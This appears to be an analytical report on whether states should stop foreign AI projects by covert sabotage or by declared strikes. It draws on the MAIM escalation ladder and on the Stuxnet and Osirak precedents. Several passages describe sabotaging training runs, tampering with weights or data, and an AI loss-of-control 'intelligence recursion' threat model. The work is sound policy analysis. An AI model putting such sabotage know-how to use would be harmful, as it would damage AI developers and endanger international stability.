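# Covert sabotage and openly declared force as ways to stop foreign AI projects

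## The two options and the range between them

A government that fears a foreign artificial intelligence (AI) project, and has failed to stop it by persuasion, export controls or treaty, has two forcible options left. It can sabotage the project secretly and deny responsibility, or it can attack openly, with bombs or a cyberattack, and give its reasons. States have done both to nuclear programmes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and neither government has officially admitted to it. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the Pentagon discussed the attack at a press conference. No state is publicly known to have attacked an AI project to stop dangerous AI, so nearly all analysis of the choice relies on analogy.

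The idea of attacking foreign AI projects has reached policy papers quickly. In 2023 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for governments to be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that great powers could already wreck one another's AI projects and should build a system of deterrence on that ability. Under this system, which it named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a study of US-Chinese rivalry over AI that matches people across most tasks. Within days the study drew press coverage for raising the possibility of attacks on Chinese data centres, including Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To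 Consider Military Strikes*.

### What the target is, and why a rival might fear it

A leading AI project needs a great many specialised chips, a data centre to house and cool them, as much power as a town or city uses, and a fairly small staff who know how to use it all. In a training run, the chips process a vast body of data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so they can restart from it if something breaks. Unlike a centrifuge, the finished weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and their owner can keep a spare on another continent.

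Hendrycks and his co-authors give two reasons why a state might want to stop a rival's AI project. The first is that the project might succeed. Advanced AI might let the rival locate an opponent's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or cripple a country's infrastructure in one sudden cyberattack. At the extreme, the rival would gain what they call a strategic monopoly, in which other states' nuclear weapons no longer protect them. The second reason is that the rival might lose control of what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans involved. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if this sped up research only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They consider loss of control the default result of running such a process at full speed.

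The MAIM argument rests on a rival feeling threatened whether the project succeeds or fails, since success could bring domination and failure could bring an accident. A rival that fears domination will object even to a perfectly safe project, and the project's owner has every reason to continue. The owner might listen to a warning about an accident, because an accident would hurt the owner too. An attacker would probably have both motives and would have good reason to publicise only the fear of an accident.

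Both fears are also predictions, so force based on them would be either preventive or pre-emptive. Preventive action is taken against a danger expected later, while pre-emptive action answers an attack the defender thinks is imminent. A training run is not an attack, so a strike on one would almost always be preventive, whatever the attacker called it. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words without defining either, but their historical examples are plainly preventive: Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme.

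### Covert, clandestine, unacknowledged, declared

"Covert" and "clandestine" mean much the same in ordinary speech, but officials distinguish between them. NDU Press (2019), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, says poor understanding of the difference has caused a good deal of confusion over oversight. A clandestine action is meant to go unnoticed. A covert action may have effects that everyone can see, but its sponsor hides or denies its part. If hackers corrupt a training run and the engineers blame the poor result on bad luck, the operation was clandestine. If a data centre's cooling fails in a way that can only be sabotage, and no government admits to it, the operation was covert.

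According to DeVine's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022), American law defines covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the government intends its role to be neither apparent nor publicly acknowledged. The president must sign a written finding, and the intelligence committees of Congress must generally be told of the operation beforehand. The statute exempts "traditional military activities", meaning operations under a military commander in a present or expected conflict where the overall American role is public. These operations can also be secret, but the armed services committees generally learn of them after they have begun. The same intrusion into a foreign data centre could therefore fall under either regime, depending on who commands it and whether it is part of such a conflict.

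The traditional aim of covert action is deniability, the sponsor's ability to deny responsibility without being publicly proved wrong. In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) trace this doctrine to a 1948 US National Security Council directive and argue that it rarely described reality. The 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the large paramilitary campaigns in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan were open secrets. In many cases the target knew who was responsible. Cormac and Aldrich propose thinking of covert action as "unacknowledged" activity instead, where plausibility is a matter of degree and several audiences know different amounts.

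That correction matters for AI because attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation, usually starts from motive and means, and only a handful of states would have both the motive to stop a leading AI project and the skill to do it quietly. An attacker could hope that the sabotage went unnoticed, but once the victim noticed, the attacker could hope for little more than an unacknowledged action, in which the attacker is widely known or suspected but does not admit responsibility.

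Declared enforcement is force or disruption that the government responsible publicly admits and justifies by a stated rule or threat. Often the government has announced a red line beforehand, an act or threshold that would trigger the response. In a 2016 essay for War on the Rocks, Poznansky and Perkoski point out that hiding an operation until it is over and hiding who ordered it are separate choices. For example, a government can keep a bombing raid secret until it happens and then publicly admit to it.

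### Means and public stance

The method of an attack is separate from what the attacker says about it afterwards. The attacker can use computer intrusion or a kinetic attack, meaning physical destruction by bombs, missiles, drones or explosives. With either method, it can then deny the act, keep silent or declare it, and there are historical examples of each combination. Discussions of the subject tend to conflate method with secrecy, treating "cyber" as a synonym for secret and "military" as a synonym for open.

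| | Denied | Silent | Declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber** | Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election | Stuxnet, against Iran's enrichment plant | US disruption of Iranian communications and sensors, 2026 |
| **Kinetic** | Russian intervention in Ukraine in 2014, at first | Israel's 2007 air strike on a reactor in Syria, officially admitted in 2018 | US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 |

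The Russian operation of 2016 fits less well than some of the other examples because it mixed hacking with propaganda and damaged no machinery. Insider sabotage, such as a bribed technician tampering with training data, doesn't fit neatly in either row, but it is closer to the cyber row because it causes no explosions.

Silence deserves a separate column from denial because only a denial can turn out to be a lie. Brown and Fazal, in *#SorryNotSorry*, find that states accused of cyber operations typically neither confirm nor deny them, and instead decline to comment or issue a statement that only sounds like a denial. They argue that this ambiguity lets a state keep a crisis stable while it remains a suspect, which it may want to be. States also use this ambiguity when they attack with explosives. An essay at E-International Relations describes Russia's "unacknowledged yet identifiable kinetic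 operations" as a way of exploiting it against NATO.

The declared cyber operation is the newest of the six combinations. *Layered Ambiguity* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel's commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, dates the first public American acknowledgement of one to 2016. That operation, Glowing Symphony, was meant to deny the Islamic State use of the internet, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2018) obtained. Britain acknowledged its own operation against the Islamic State in 2018. Most governments still say nothing. Hurel's practical reasons are that opponents learn from a tactic once they know of it, and that an intruder who admits to an operation finds it harder to stay inside the network.

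Iran, unlike the Islamic State, has a recognised government. In March 2026, days into the American and Israeli war there, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, told reporters that cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensor networks. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) noted that he gave little detail, but the top US officer had acknowledged a specific operation against a specific state. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (2026) records that at the same day's briefing the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, said the campaign's aims included ensuring that Iran would never have nuclear weapons. Britain has so far been vaguer. Matthews (2026), in *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, reported that General Sir Rob Magowan, who runs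 Britain's cyber command, confirmed in November 2026 that its forces conduct offensive operations. That general admission falls well short of acknowledging a particular attack and defending it.

Both American examples accompanied bombing campaigns that the United States had already acknowledged, so admitting to the cyber part had few further consequences. There is very little precedent for a government disabling a rival's data centre by cyberattack in peacetime and saying so the same day.

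Stances also change with time. In 2018 the United States covertly attacked the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" it blamed for election interference. Two years later a newspaper columnist asked President Trump whether he had launched the attack, and he replied "Correct", according to CNN's *Trump confirms US conducted cyberattack against Russia in 2018* (2020). An official who approves a deniable operation relies on the discretion of everyone who later holds office. A single operation can also have several stances at once. The American raid that seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 was fully public. Caine mentioned Cyber Command among the agencies that had helped, and Trump credited "a certain expertise" for the blackout in Caracas. Cyber Command kept quiet, and RUSI's analyst could not tell whether hackers, jamming or graphite bombs had caused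 the blackout. Similarly, the Pentagon listed Cyber Command among the commands that supported the June 2025 strikes on Iran, with almost no indication of what it had done (DefenseScoop, 2025).

### The MAIM ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out a five-rung escalation ladder, the most developed account of how a state might move among these options against an AI target. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and strategists since the Cold War have drawn ladders to show the steps by which it might happen.

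Espionage is at the bottom of the range. Intelligence services read an AI developer's internal messages, break into employees' phones and watch its facilities to learn what the project is and where it is vulnerable. This damages nothing, and the operation is clandestine in the strict sense.

The next rung up is what Hendrycks and colleagues call the covert sabotage threshold. Insiders, some of them blackmailed, tamper with weights, training data or chip factories. Hackers degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected, or make chips fail more often than they should. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this rung to Stuxnet and note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives the saboteur cover. They also put theft of the weights here, although stealing a copy leaves the original intact, so it doesn't delay the target's project and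 may well speed up the thief's.

The next threshold is overt sabotage. Attackers target the cooling systems, the nearby power plants or the code itself, and stop the work in a way that its owner cannot mistake for an accident. Past the kinetic threshold, they physically attack the data centre or the power plant that feeds it. The paper says such an attack is probably unnecessary, and recommends that states build up their cyber capabilities so that nobody has to resort to one. The last stage is broader hostilities, meaning large attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

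Spying comes first, and the first damaging step after it is covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this order because they expect hidden cyberattacks to disrupt a project severely "with minimal diplomatic fallout". They give a plausible mechanism for the disruption but no argument that the diplomatic consequences would be mild.

The thresholds on the ladder mark different kinds of change. A state crosses from espionage to covert sabotage when it goes from watching a project to damaging it. The overt threshold depends on whether the victim can see the sabotage, the kinetic threshold on the means used, and the threshold for broader hostilities on how much of the rival's country is under attack. None of them depends on whether the attacker declares what it is doing. A state could burn out a cooling system or bomb a building without publicly acknowledging it. The ladder therefore leaves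 the choice between covert action and declared enforcement open at every rung above espionage.

Under the plan, states would discuss the escalation ladder with each other, so that each side knows the steps, knows the other is ready to take them, and doesn't mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats as open research problems how countries could communicate their ladders to each other, how they could keep retaliation narrow, and what de-escalation would look like. A state that publishes a ladder that includes covert sabotage also makes itself the obvious suspect whenever a rival's training run goes wrong. Climbing the ladder takes time, too. Leaders are supposed to move up a rung when the one below has failed, but if sabotage works by producing a disappointing model, it may take months to tell whether it has failed. A state that fears a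 recursion may not think it can wait that long.

### How to compare the options

The obvious first measure of an attack is delay, meaning how much later the project reaches the capability its rivals fear than it would have otherwise. The amount of equipment destroyed is a poor guide to delay if the owner has spare chips and a recent checkpoint. The same 2025 paper borrows the nuclear term "breakout time", roughly how long a state would need to regain a dangerous capability, and suggests that it could be very short for anyone who already has AI able to automate research. Calendar time can also understate the effect of an attack. If research were running ten times faster than now, a one-month interruption would prevent as much progress as a ten-month interruption would today.

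Another factor is the risk of retaliation, meaning whether the victim hits back, how hard, and whether the exchange escalates. A victim may hold back if it is unsure who attacked it, or if the attacker leaves it room to pretend that nothing happened. But a victim that is unsure who attacked it may also hit the wrong country.

The deterrent effect applies to everyone who might start or restart such a project, including the victim. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment does so by threatening harm beyond that failure. Most of the MAIM ladder works by denial, because the threat is that the project will not be allowed to finish. The threat to non-AI assets at the top of the ladder is punishment. Whether MAIM would deter anyone is sharply disputed.

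Legitimacy is the degree to which other governments and the attacker's own public accept the act as justified, which depends only partly on whether it is legal. A state can argue publicly for an attack it declares, but it can't defend sabotage it denies, however good its reasons were.

An attack also sets a precedent that changes the shared expectation about what states may do. The next state to rely on that precedent may have a weaker case or a different target. This matters most to countries with large data centres, which are also best placed to attack those of other countries.

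## How covert sabotage slowed Iran's uranium enrichment

Stuxnet, the precedent Hendrycks and colleagues cite, took place under conditions that favoured covert action. Its sponsors had years to work, excellent intelligence and a fragile target. Even so, experts disagree about whether it delayed Iran's uranium enrichment by two years, a few months or not at all.

The sabotage targeted the enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran. A centrifuge there is a tall cylinder whose rotor spins uranium gas at about 63,000 revolutions per minute, which separates the lighter uranium atoms needed for a chain reaction from the heavier ones. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so Iranian engineers piped 164 of them together into a cascade. The plant produced low-enriched uranium, of which about 3.5 per cent is the lighter kind. It can fuel a power station, and further enrichment can bring it to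 the 90 per cent used in a bomb. Iran's centrifuge, the IR-1, came from an old European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. It broke constantly, so sabotage could pass for ordinary breakdowns. Iran coped with the failures by building new machines faster than the old ones broke.

### From a plan in 2006 to exposure in 2010

Most public knowledge of the operation's origins comes from unnamed officials who spoke to David Sanger of the New York Times, whose June 2012 article the Irish Times reprinted as *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*. By this account, President George W. Bush had few good options in 2006. Iran had resumed enrichment, European governments were divided over sanctions, and Bush had lost credibility by wrongly accusing Iraq of rebuilding its nuclear programme. Vice President Dick Cheney and others urged him to consider bombing, but the administration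 concluded after reviews that an attack would inflame the region, with uncertain results. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, to little effect. General James Cartwright and intelligence officials then proposed a computer weapon that would damage the centrifuges from inside the plant. One participant said the goal was to "throw a little sand in the gears" and gain some time.

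The officials said that the US National Security Agency and Israel's Unit 8200 wrote the worm together, under the code name Olympic Games. Israel brought technical skill and detailed intelligence about Natanz. The Americans also wanted to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran, and they thought its leaders would trust the sabotage only if Israelis were deeply involved. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) cited a separate Washington Post report that also named the two countries. To test the worm, American laboratories wrecked centrifuges that Libya had handed over in 2003, which had the same basic design as those at Natanz. Near the end of Bush's term, officials spread the rubble of one centrifuge on a conference table in the White House Situation Room.

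Ralph Langner, a security consultant, later analysed Stuxnet's code to work out its purpose. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) found that it contained two quite different attacks. The earlier version, which somebody uploaded to a public virus-scanning site in 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges to strain the rotors so that they would break early, though not necessarily during the attack. Meanwhile, the operators saw 21 seconds of earlier, normal readings repeated in a loop, according to a condensed text of the same study (The Langner Group, *To kill a centrifuge*).

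The later version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. About once a month it made them spin too fast for 15 minutes, or slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up. Langner found the looped recordings only in the earlier version, though popular accounts attribute them to this one as well. The later version stopped the readings from updating, which was enough to hide the changes because rotor speed is supposed to stay constant. Anyone in the hall without ear protectors could still have heard 164 machines slowing down.

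Officials cited in The Irish Times said that centrifuges began spinning out of control in 2008 and the Iranians had no idea why. One planner had expected them to "blame bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". President Barack Obama, who took office in January 2009, continued the programme and approved its attacks step by step.

The 2009 version could copy itself from one computer to another, which made it much easier to find. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it, and security researchers around the world began analyzing it. American officials said a programming error had let the worm escape from Natanz on an engineer's computer, and Vice President Joe Biden blamed the Israelis. Langner says the worm cannot have escaped that way, because an infected controller at the plant held nothing that could infect a laptop. He thinks contractors who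 worked at Natanz carried the worm to their other customers, whose own contractors spread it further. It eventually reached roughly 100,000 computers.

Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down. They couldn't tell him how much the Iranians knew, but they had evidence that the worm was still doing damage, so he let the operation continue. Langner doubts that Obama had much choice. The attackers could not disable the code already inside Iran's controllers, and in August 2010 they lost contact with the worm when Iran's telecoms provider blocked the servers they had used to direct it.

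The researchers who analyzed the worm reached no conclusion about who wrote it, and the public case against the United States and Israel rests largely on press accounts from 2012. Neither country has admitted responsibility, and Obama worried that an American admission would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. But Langner remarks on how eager Sanger's sources were to take credit, and Israeli officials reportedly "grinned widely" when asked about the worm. The operation was hidden from the public until 2010 and has been an open secret since 2012.

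### A thousand centrifuges

The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly counted the machines at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) examined the agency's reports in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* and found that Iran had decommissioned and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed by November 2009. Most of the visible trouble was in one section of the plant, where 11 of 18 cascades were disconnected by February 2010.

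Albright and colleagues had no direct evidence that the worm was responsible, but inferred it from the scale and timing of the losses and from details in the code. Officials close to the IAEA told them that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, so Iran had lost a year's worth of machines in a few months. The code contained a motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, which exactly matched the nominal frequency for the IR-1 that a government official had given their institute in 2008. In November 2010 the head of Iran's atomic agency said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which is consistent with their inference. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges, but neither man named Stuxnet.

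A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses, though it would be odd for the machines to run for so long before failing. Stuxnet acted only where it found particular makes of motor-control equipment, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used them. They called the worm only "a reasonable explanation". Langner, who had no doubt about the intended target, also allows that the problems of 2009 could have had some other cause.

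The American officials also spoke of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but dated the loss to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm became public. A second loss of that size is hard to find in the IAEA's figures. A thousand machines make up six cascades, and the number of working cascades stayed at 23 or 24 for most of 2010 before rising to 29 by November. Perhaps both accounts describe the same machines and one has the date wrong, or perhaps Iran repaired the summer's damage between inspections. If the officials are right, the operation had its greatest success after it was exposed.

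The worm may not have broken all the machines that Iran removed. Footage from the inspectors' cameras showed some wreckage, but also Iranian staff carting away centrifuges that had seemed to be working well. An official quoted in The Irish Times said the Iranians "overreacted." When a few machines failed, they would shut down the whole group of 164 to look for sabotage, and they dismissed people. They came to distrust their instruments so much that, according to talk at the IAEA, they posted staff in the plant to radio back what they saw.

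### How much delay it caused

Estimates of the delay vary widely. The Obama administration internally estimated 18 months to two years, and Langner independently estimated two years. Other American officials said in 2010 that Iran was three to five years from a bomb because of technical problems at Natanz, and parts of the press credited the worm.

Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, disputed that story. The number of working cascades had fallen by 20 to 23 per cent for about 18 months, so Iran would have lost only about four months' production even if output had fallen in proportion. But output rose, because Iran was getting about 75 per cent more enrichment out of each centrifuge than before.

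| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Low-enriched uranium produced per month |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 30 | 53 kg |
| October 2009 | 24 | 57 kg |
| Spring 2010 | 23 or 24 | 81 kg |
| October 2010 | 29 | 91 kg |

Two academic researchers also doubted that the worm achieved much. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that the evidence of its impact was circumstantial. She conceded that production might have grown even faster without the worm, but wrote that "it is evident that there was no setback" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*). Jon Lindsay, then at the University of California, concluded in a 2013 article that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

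The longer record seems to support the doubters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. These figures appear to include the weight of the fluorine in the uranium compound, which Jones leaves out. With the fluorine included, Jones's total for October 2010 is about 3,180 kilograms, so roughly two-thirds of the growth came after the worm had been exposed. The growth is good evidence that the sabotage did no lasting harm to enrichment, but much weaker evidence about whether it caused a delay in 2009 and 2010, because a programme that loses a year can still grow afterwards.

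All these figures can be true, because they measure different things. Iran could lose 1,000 machines and still produce more enriched uranium if the remaining ones worked better. Production could also rise every quarter but stay below what it would have been without the worm. The length of the delay depends on what Iran would have done otherwise, which inspectors can't observe.

A rough calculation shows how much the estimated delay depends on what Iran would have done without the sabotage. In 2010, 24 cascades produced about 80 kilograms a month. If Iran would otherwise have kept 30 cascades running equally well, it would have produced 100 kilograms a month and matched 18 months of actual output in a little over 14, so the delay was less than four months. If it would have run every centrifuge it had installed by November 2009, enough for 53 cascades, it would have matched the same output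 in about eight months. Even under this generous assumption, the delay was about ten months, less than the official 18.

The officials must have counted something more to reach their estimate. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger suggested one possibility, that Iran might have built far better centrifuges without the disruption, though outsiders "will never know" whether it would have. Officials were also estimating the delay to Iran's weapons capability, which depends on more than the amount of enriched uranium. They were also judging their own programme, which gave them a motive to give a high estimate.

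Stuxnet was probably not the only sabotage. In 2026 Symantec's *Fast16* described malicious software that falsified computer simulations of high explosives, almost certainly to mislead people researching nuclear weapons. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* dates it to around 2005 and suggests that it belonged to the same campaign if the target was Iran and the sponsor was America or Israel. If so, Iran may have lost some time in weapons research, which IAEA centrifuge counts would not show, and Iran could not have reported false results it never discovered. Outsiders also don't know how many controllers Stuxnet infected, whether the pressure version broke anything, or when Iran first realised what was happening.

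### The price of secrecy

The attackers chose to make the damage look like poor reliability, and Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. In a shorter article, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet*, he says most of that money went on the pressure version, because its makers had to test it on a working replica of an Iranian cascade filled with real uranium gas.

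Secrecy also limited the damage. Langner thinks the pressure version could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once for every controller it infected. But Iranian engineers would have examined the wreckage and found the cause fairly easily, so the attackers settled for shortening the machines' lives. The sabotage was slow, too. Bush's officials were looking for options in 2006, the first centrifuges went wrong in 2008, and Iran replaced the thousand centrifuges in late 2009 at the earliest.

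An invented example shows when such restraint increases the total damage. Suppose that a saboteur breaks the same number of machines every month, that the victim has the same chance of discovering the sabotage each month, and that discovery ends the operation. If the monthly chance of discovery is *p*, the operation lasts 1/*p* months on average, so the expected damage is the monthly damage divided by *p*. A cautious saboteur who breaks 20 machines a month, with a 2 per cent chance of discovery, can expect to last 50 months and break 1,000. A bolder one who breaks 100 a month, with a 20 per cent chance of discovery, can expect to last five months and break 500. Breaking five times as many machines each month increases the expected total only if the chance of discovery rises less than fivefold.

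Natanz suited the cautious approach because so many of its centrifuges broke even without sabotage. At a failure rate of 10 per cent a year, a plant with 8,700 centrifuges loses about 70 a month. If sabotage broke another 20, that might look like normal variation, but another 100 would more than double the month's losses.

A deadline can reverse the result. After one year, the cautious saboteur in the example has broken an average of 215 machines and the bold one 466, and the cautious one takes nearly three years to catch up. The saboteurs at Natanz could be patient because, in Langner's judgement, Iran was in no great hurry to build up its uranium stock.

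The example also leaves out repairs, which may be its most serious fault. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, enough to replace 20 machines a month for more than 20 years. If a saboteur does damage slowly enough to hide it, the target may be able to repair it just as fast, and the sabotage then achieves little beyond expense and confusion.

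Langner argues that open destruction would have done no better. Iran already knew how to mass-produce the IR-1, so Langner thinks wrecking every working centrifuge at once would have set it back no more than the two years he credits to Stuxnet. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges to an earthquake in 1981 and still got the bomb. The slow method also had the advantage of making Iranian engineers doubt their own competence. Langner is persuasive that Iran could have replaced its centrifuges, but the claim that the two methods were equally effective depends on his two-year figure, and by Jones's numbers the slow method achieved far less.

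The attackers seem to have come to care less about secrecy. The pressure version sat on the virus-scanning site for six years before anyone recognised it, while VirusBlokAda found the cruder speed version after perhaps a year. Langner suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that new people had taken charge who worried less about discovery and may even have seen some benefit in showing the world what a cyberweapon could do.

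In practice, discovery ended the operation less abruptly than in the example. The attacks continued for some weeks, and Iran's suspicions kept slowing its work. According to an analysis quoted in Iran Times, the detailed knowledge of Natanz in the code must have alarmed the Iranians. The analysis cited a Western intelligence official who thought they would now hesitate to build a secret plant. Barzashka argues, however, that exposure taught Iran to protect its nuclear sites better, which made the next cyberattack harder. Iran also retaliated with cyberattacks of its own.

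### Whether it bought time for diplomacy

Obama's aides said he wanted the sabotage to give sanctions and diplomacy time to work. He told them that if it failed, Israel might bomb Iran and start a regional war. Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants in those years, and in November 2013 Iran agreed to temporarily freeze parts of its programme while talks continued. Defenders of the operation can cite this sequence, but it doesn't show that the worm caused any of it.

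The Cato Institute argues that sabotage didn't persuade Iran to compromise. Iran had offered to accept intrusive inspections in 2003, when it had only 164 centrifuges running. In 2010 it agreed, with Turkish and Brazilian help, to send low-enriched uranium abroad, and nothing suggests that it did so because of broken centrifuges. Trita Parsi, who interviewed Iranian officials at length, found that Iran had deliberately expanded its programme to show that coercion would fail unless the West also made concessions. Barzashka thought the Stuxnet worm had made a diplomatic solution harder.

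These are strong objections to the idea that sabotage pushed Iran into negotiating. They are weaker against the more modest claim that it kept Israel from attacking while other governments negotiated, which requires only that Israel believed in the delay. Israeli officials gave some sign of believing in it around the start of 2011, when they were echoing the American line that Iran was years away from a bomb. Saying so in public would have made it hard to argue for an immediate airstrike. But they may have had other reasons to say it, and the evidence that the worm restrained Israel comes mainly from anonymous Americans describing their own motives.

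The belief that the programme had suffered a major setback may have helped Iran. Barzashka argues that it let Iran carry on quietly. Jones accused the American government of comforting itself with a fiction when it should have been deciding what to do next. Iran kept adding working centrifuges and enriching uranium up to the agreement of November 2013.

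## What openly declared strikes did to nuclear programmes

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 and announced it the next day. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly attacked Iran's enrichment plants, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran. These attacks destroyed far more equipment than Stuxnet did, but it is harder to tell whether they caused more delay. Iraq responded by starting a secret weapons programme, and Iran shut out the inspectors whose counts had allowed estimates of Stuxnet's damage.

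### Osirak

Osirak was a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Reactors turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, and Israel feared that Iraq wanted Osirak for that purpose. Sabotage came before any open strike. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, mentions covert attacks on Iraqi nuclear scientists and on technology in transit to Iraq. In 1979, for instance, an explosion in a French warehouse damaged reactor parts that were about to be shipped. These attacks did not stop Iraq from getting the reactor.

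On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs, each weighing 2,000 pounds, and wrecked Iraq's Osirak reactor. The reactor had not yet started up, so there was little radioactive material to escape. Israel claimed the raid, although it could have tried to keep quiet because Iran, which was at war with Iraq, had bombed the same site the previous September. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Israel would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction for use against it, and he soon added that the attack would be a precedent for every future Israeli government. This policy, later known as the Begin doctrine, applied to every hostile state, not only Iraq.

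Many people have cited the Osirak raid as proof that bombing works. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, quotes and questions one account that the raid halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out". Iraq never made plutonium for a bomb at Osirak, and it had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in the war that followed, later thanked the commander of Israel's air force in 1981 for making his job easier.

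The blog cites the political scientist Dan Reiter, who disputes that the raid succeeded. One objection is that the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Inspectors visited it, and if they had caught Iraq cheating, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

Another objection is that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, as Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) using new Iraqi sources. Until then, Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting and political support for a weapon was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of Braut-Hegghammer's work in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. Afterwards Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of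 being able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the work in 1991.

Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effects mixed, because it made Saddam keener to get a bomb but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The raid's net effect therefore depends on how likely he was to seek a bomb anyway.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that Iraq would have needed five years to build a bomb with its reactor and ten without it. If Saddam had already decided to build one, the raid delayed it by five years. But suppose he was undecided, with a 10 per cent chance each year of choosing to go ahead. Without the raid, he would have taken an average of ten years to decide and five more to build the bomb, 15 in all. If the raid made him decide immediately, he would have had the bomb after ten years, five years sooner than without the raid.

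More generally, an attack might add *d* years to the work of building a bomb but make the country's leader decide at once to build one. If the yearly chance of that decision was otherwise *q*, the attack delays the bomb on average only if *d* is greater than 1/*q*. For an attack that adds five years, the yearly chance must be above 20 per cent. An attacker would need to know a foreign leader's intentions unusually well to be sure whether the chance was that high.

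The sum leaves out anything else that might stop the programme. Iraq's programme stopped because Saddam invaded Kuwait, lost the war and had to admit inspectors, who dismantled what they found. The Israelis who planned the raid can't take credit for that luck. If Braut-Hegghammer is right about how little Iraq was doing in 1981, the raid replaced a modest danger with a larger one.

### When bombing might backfire

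There are few other cases to check this against. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief counts only three targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure up to 2011: Osirak, the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, and Israel's strike on a Syrian reactor in 2007. It leaves out attacks on nuclear sites during the Iran–Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War, when the sites were among many targets.

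From this short list, the brief cautiously suggests that the effect of an attack depends on when it comes in a programme's development. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may decide that starting again would cost too much, and it may struggle to find another foreign supplier. Syria, which never rebuilt its reactor, fits that description. A state that is partway to making its own bomb material may either give up or rebuild. A state that has already mastered the whole process can rebuild fastest, and its officials and scientists have the most invested in continuing. The brief named Iran as a country where an attack might lead to a bomb sooner, because it could already make the material but its leaders seemed not to have agreed to build a weapon.

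In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a larger set of cases, covering every attack on a nuclear programme that governments carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. They found that neither fear of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation explained why states held back. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways, and they would accept serious consequences to do so.

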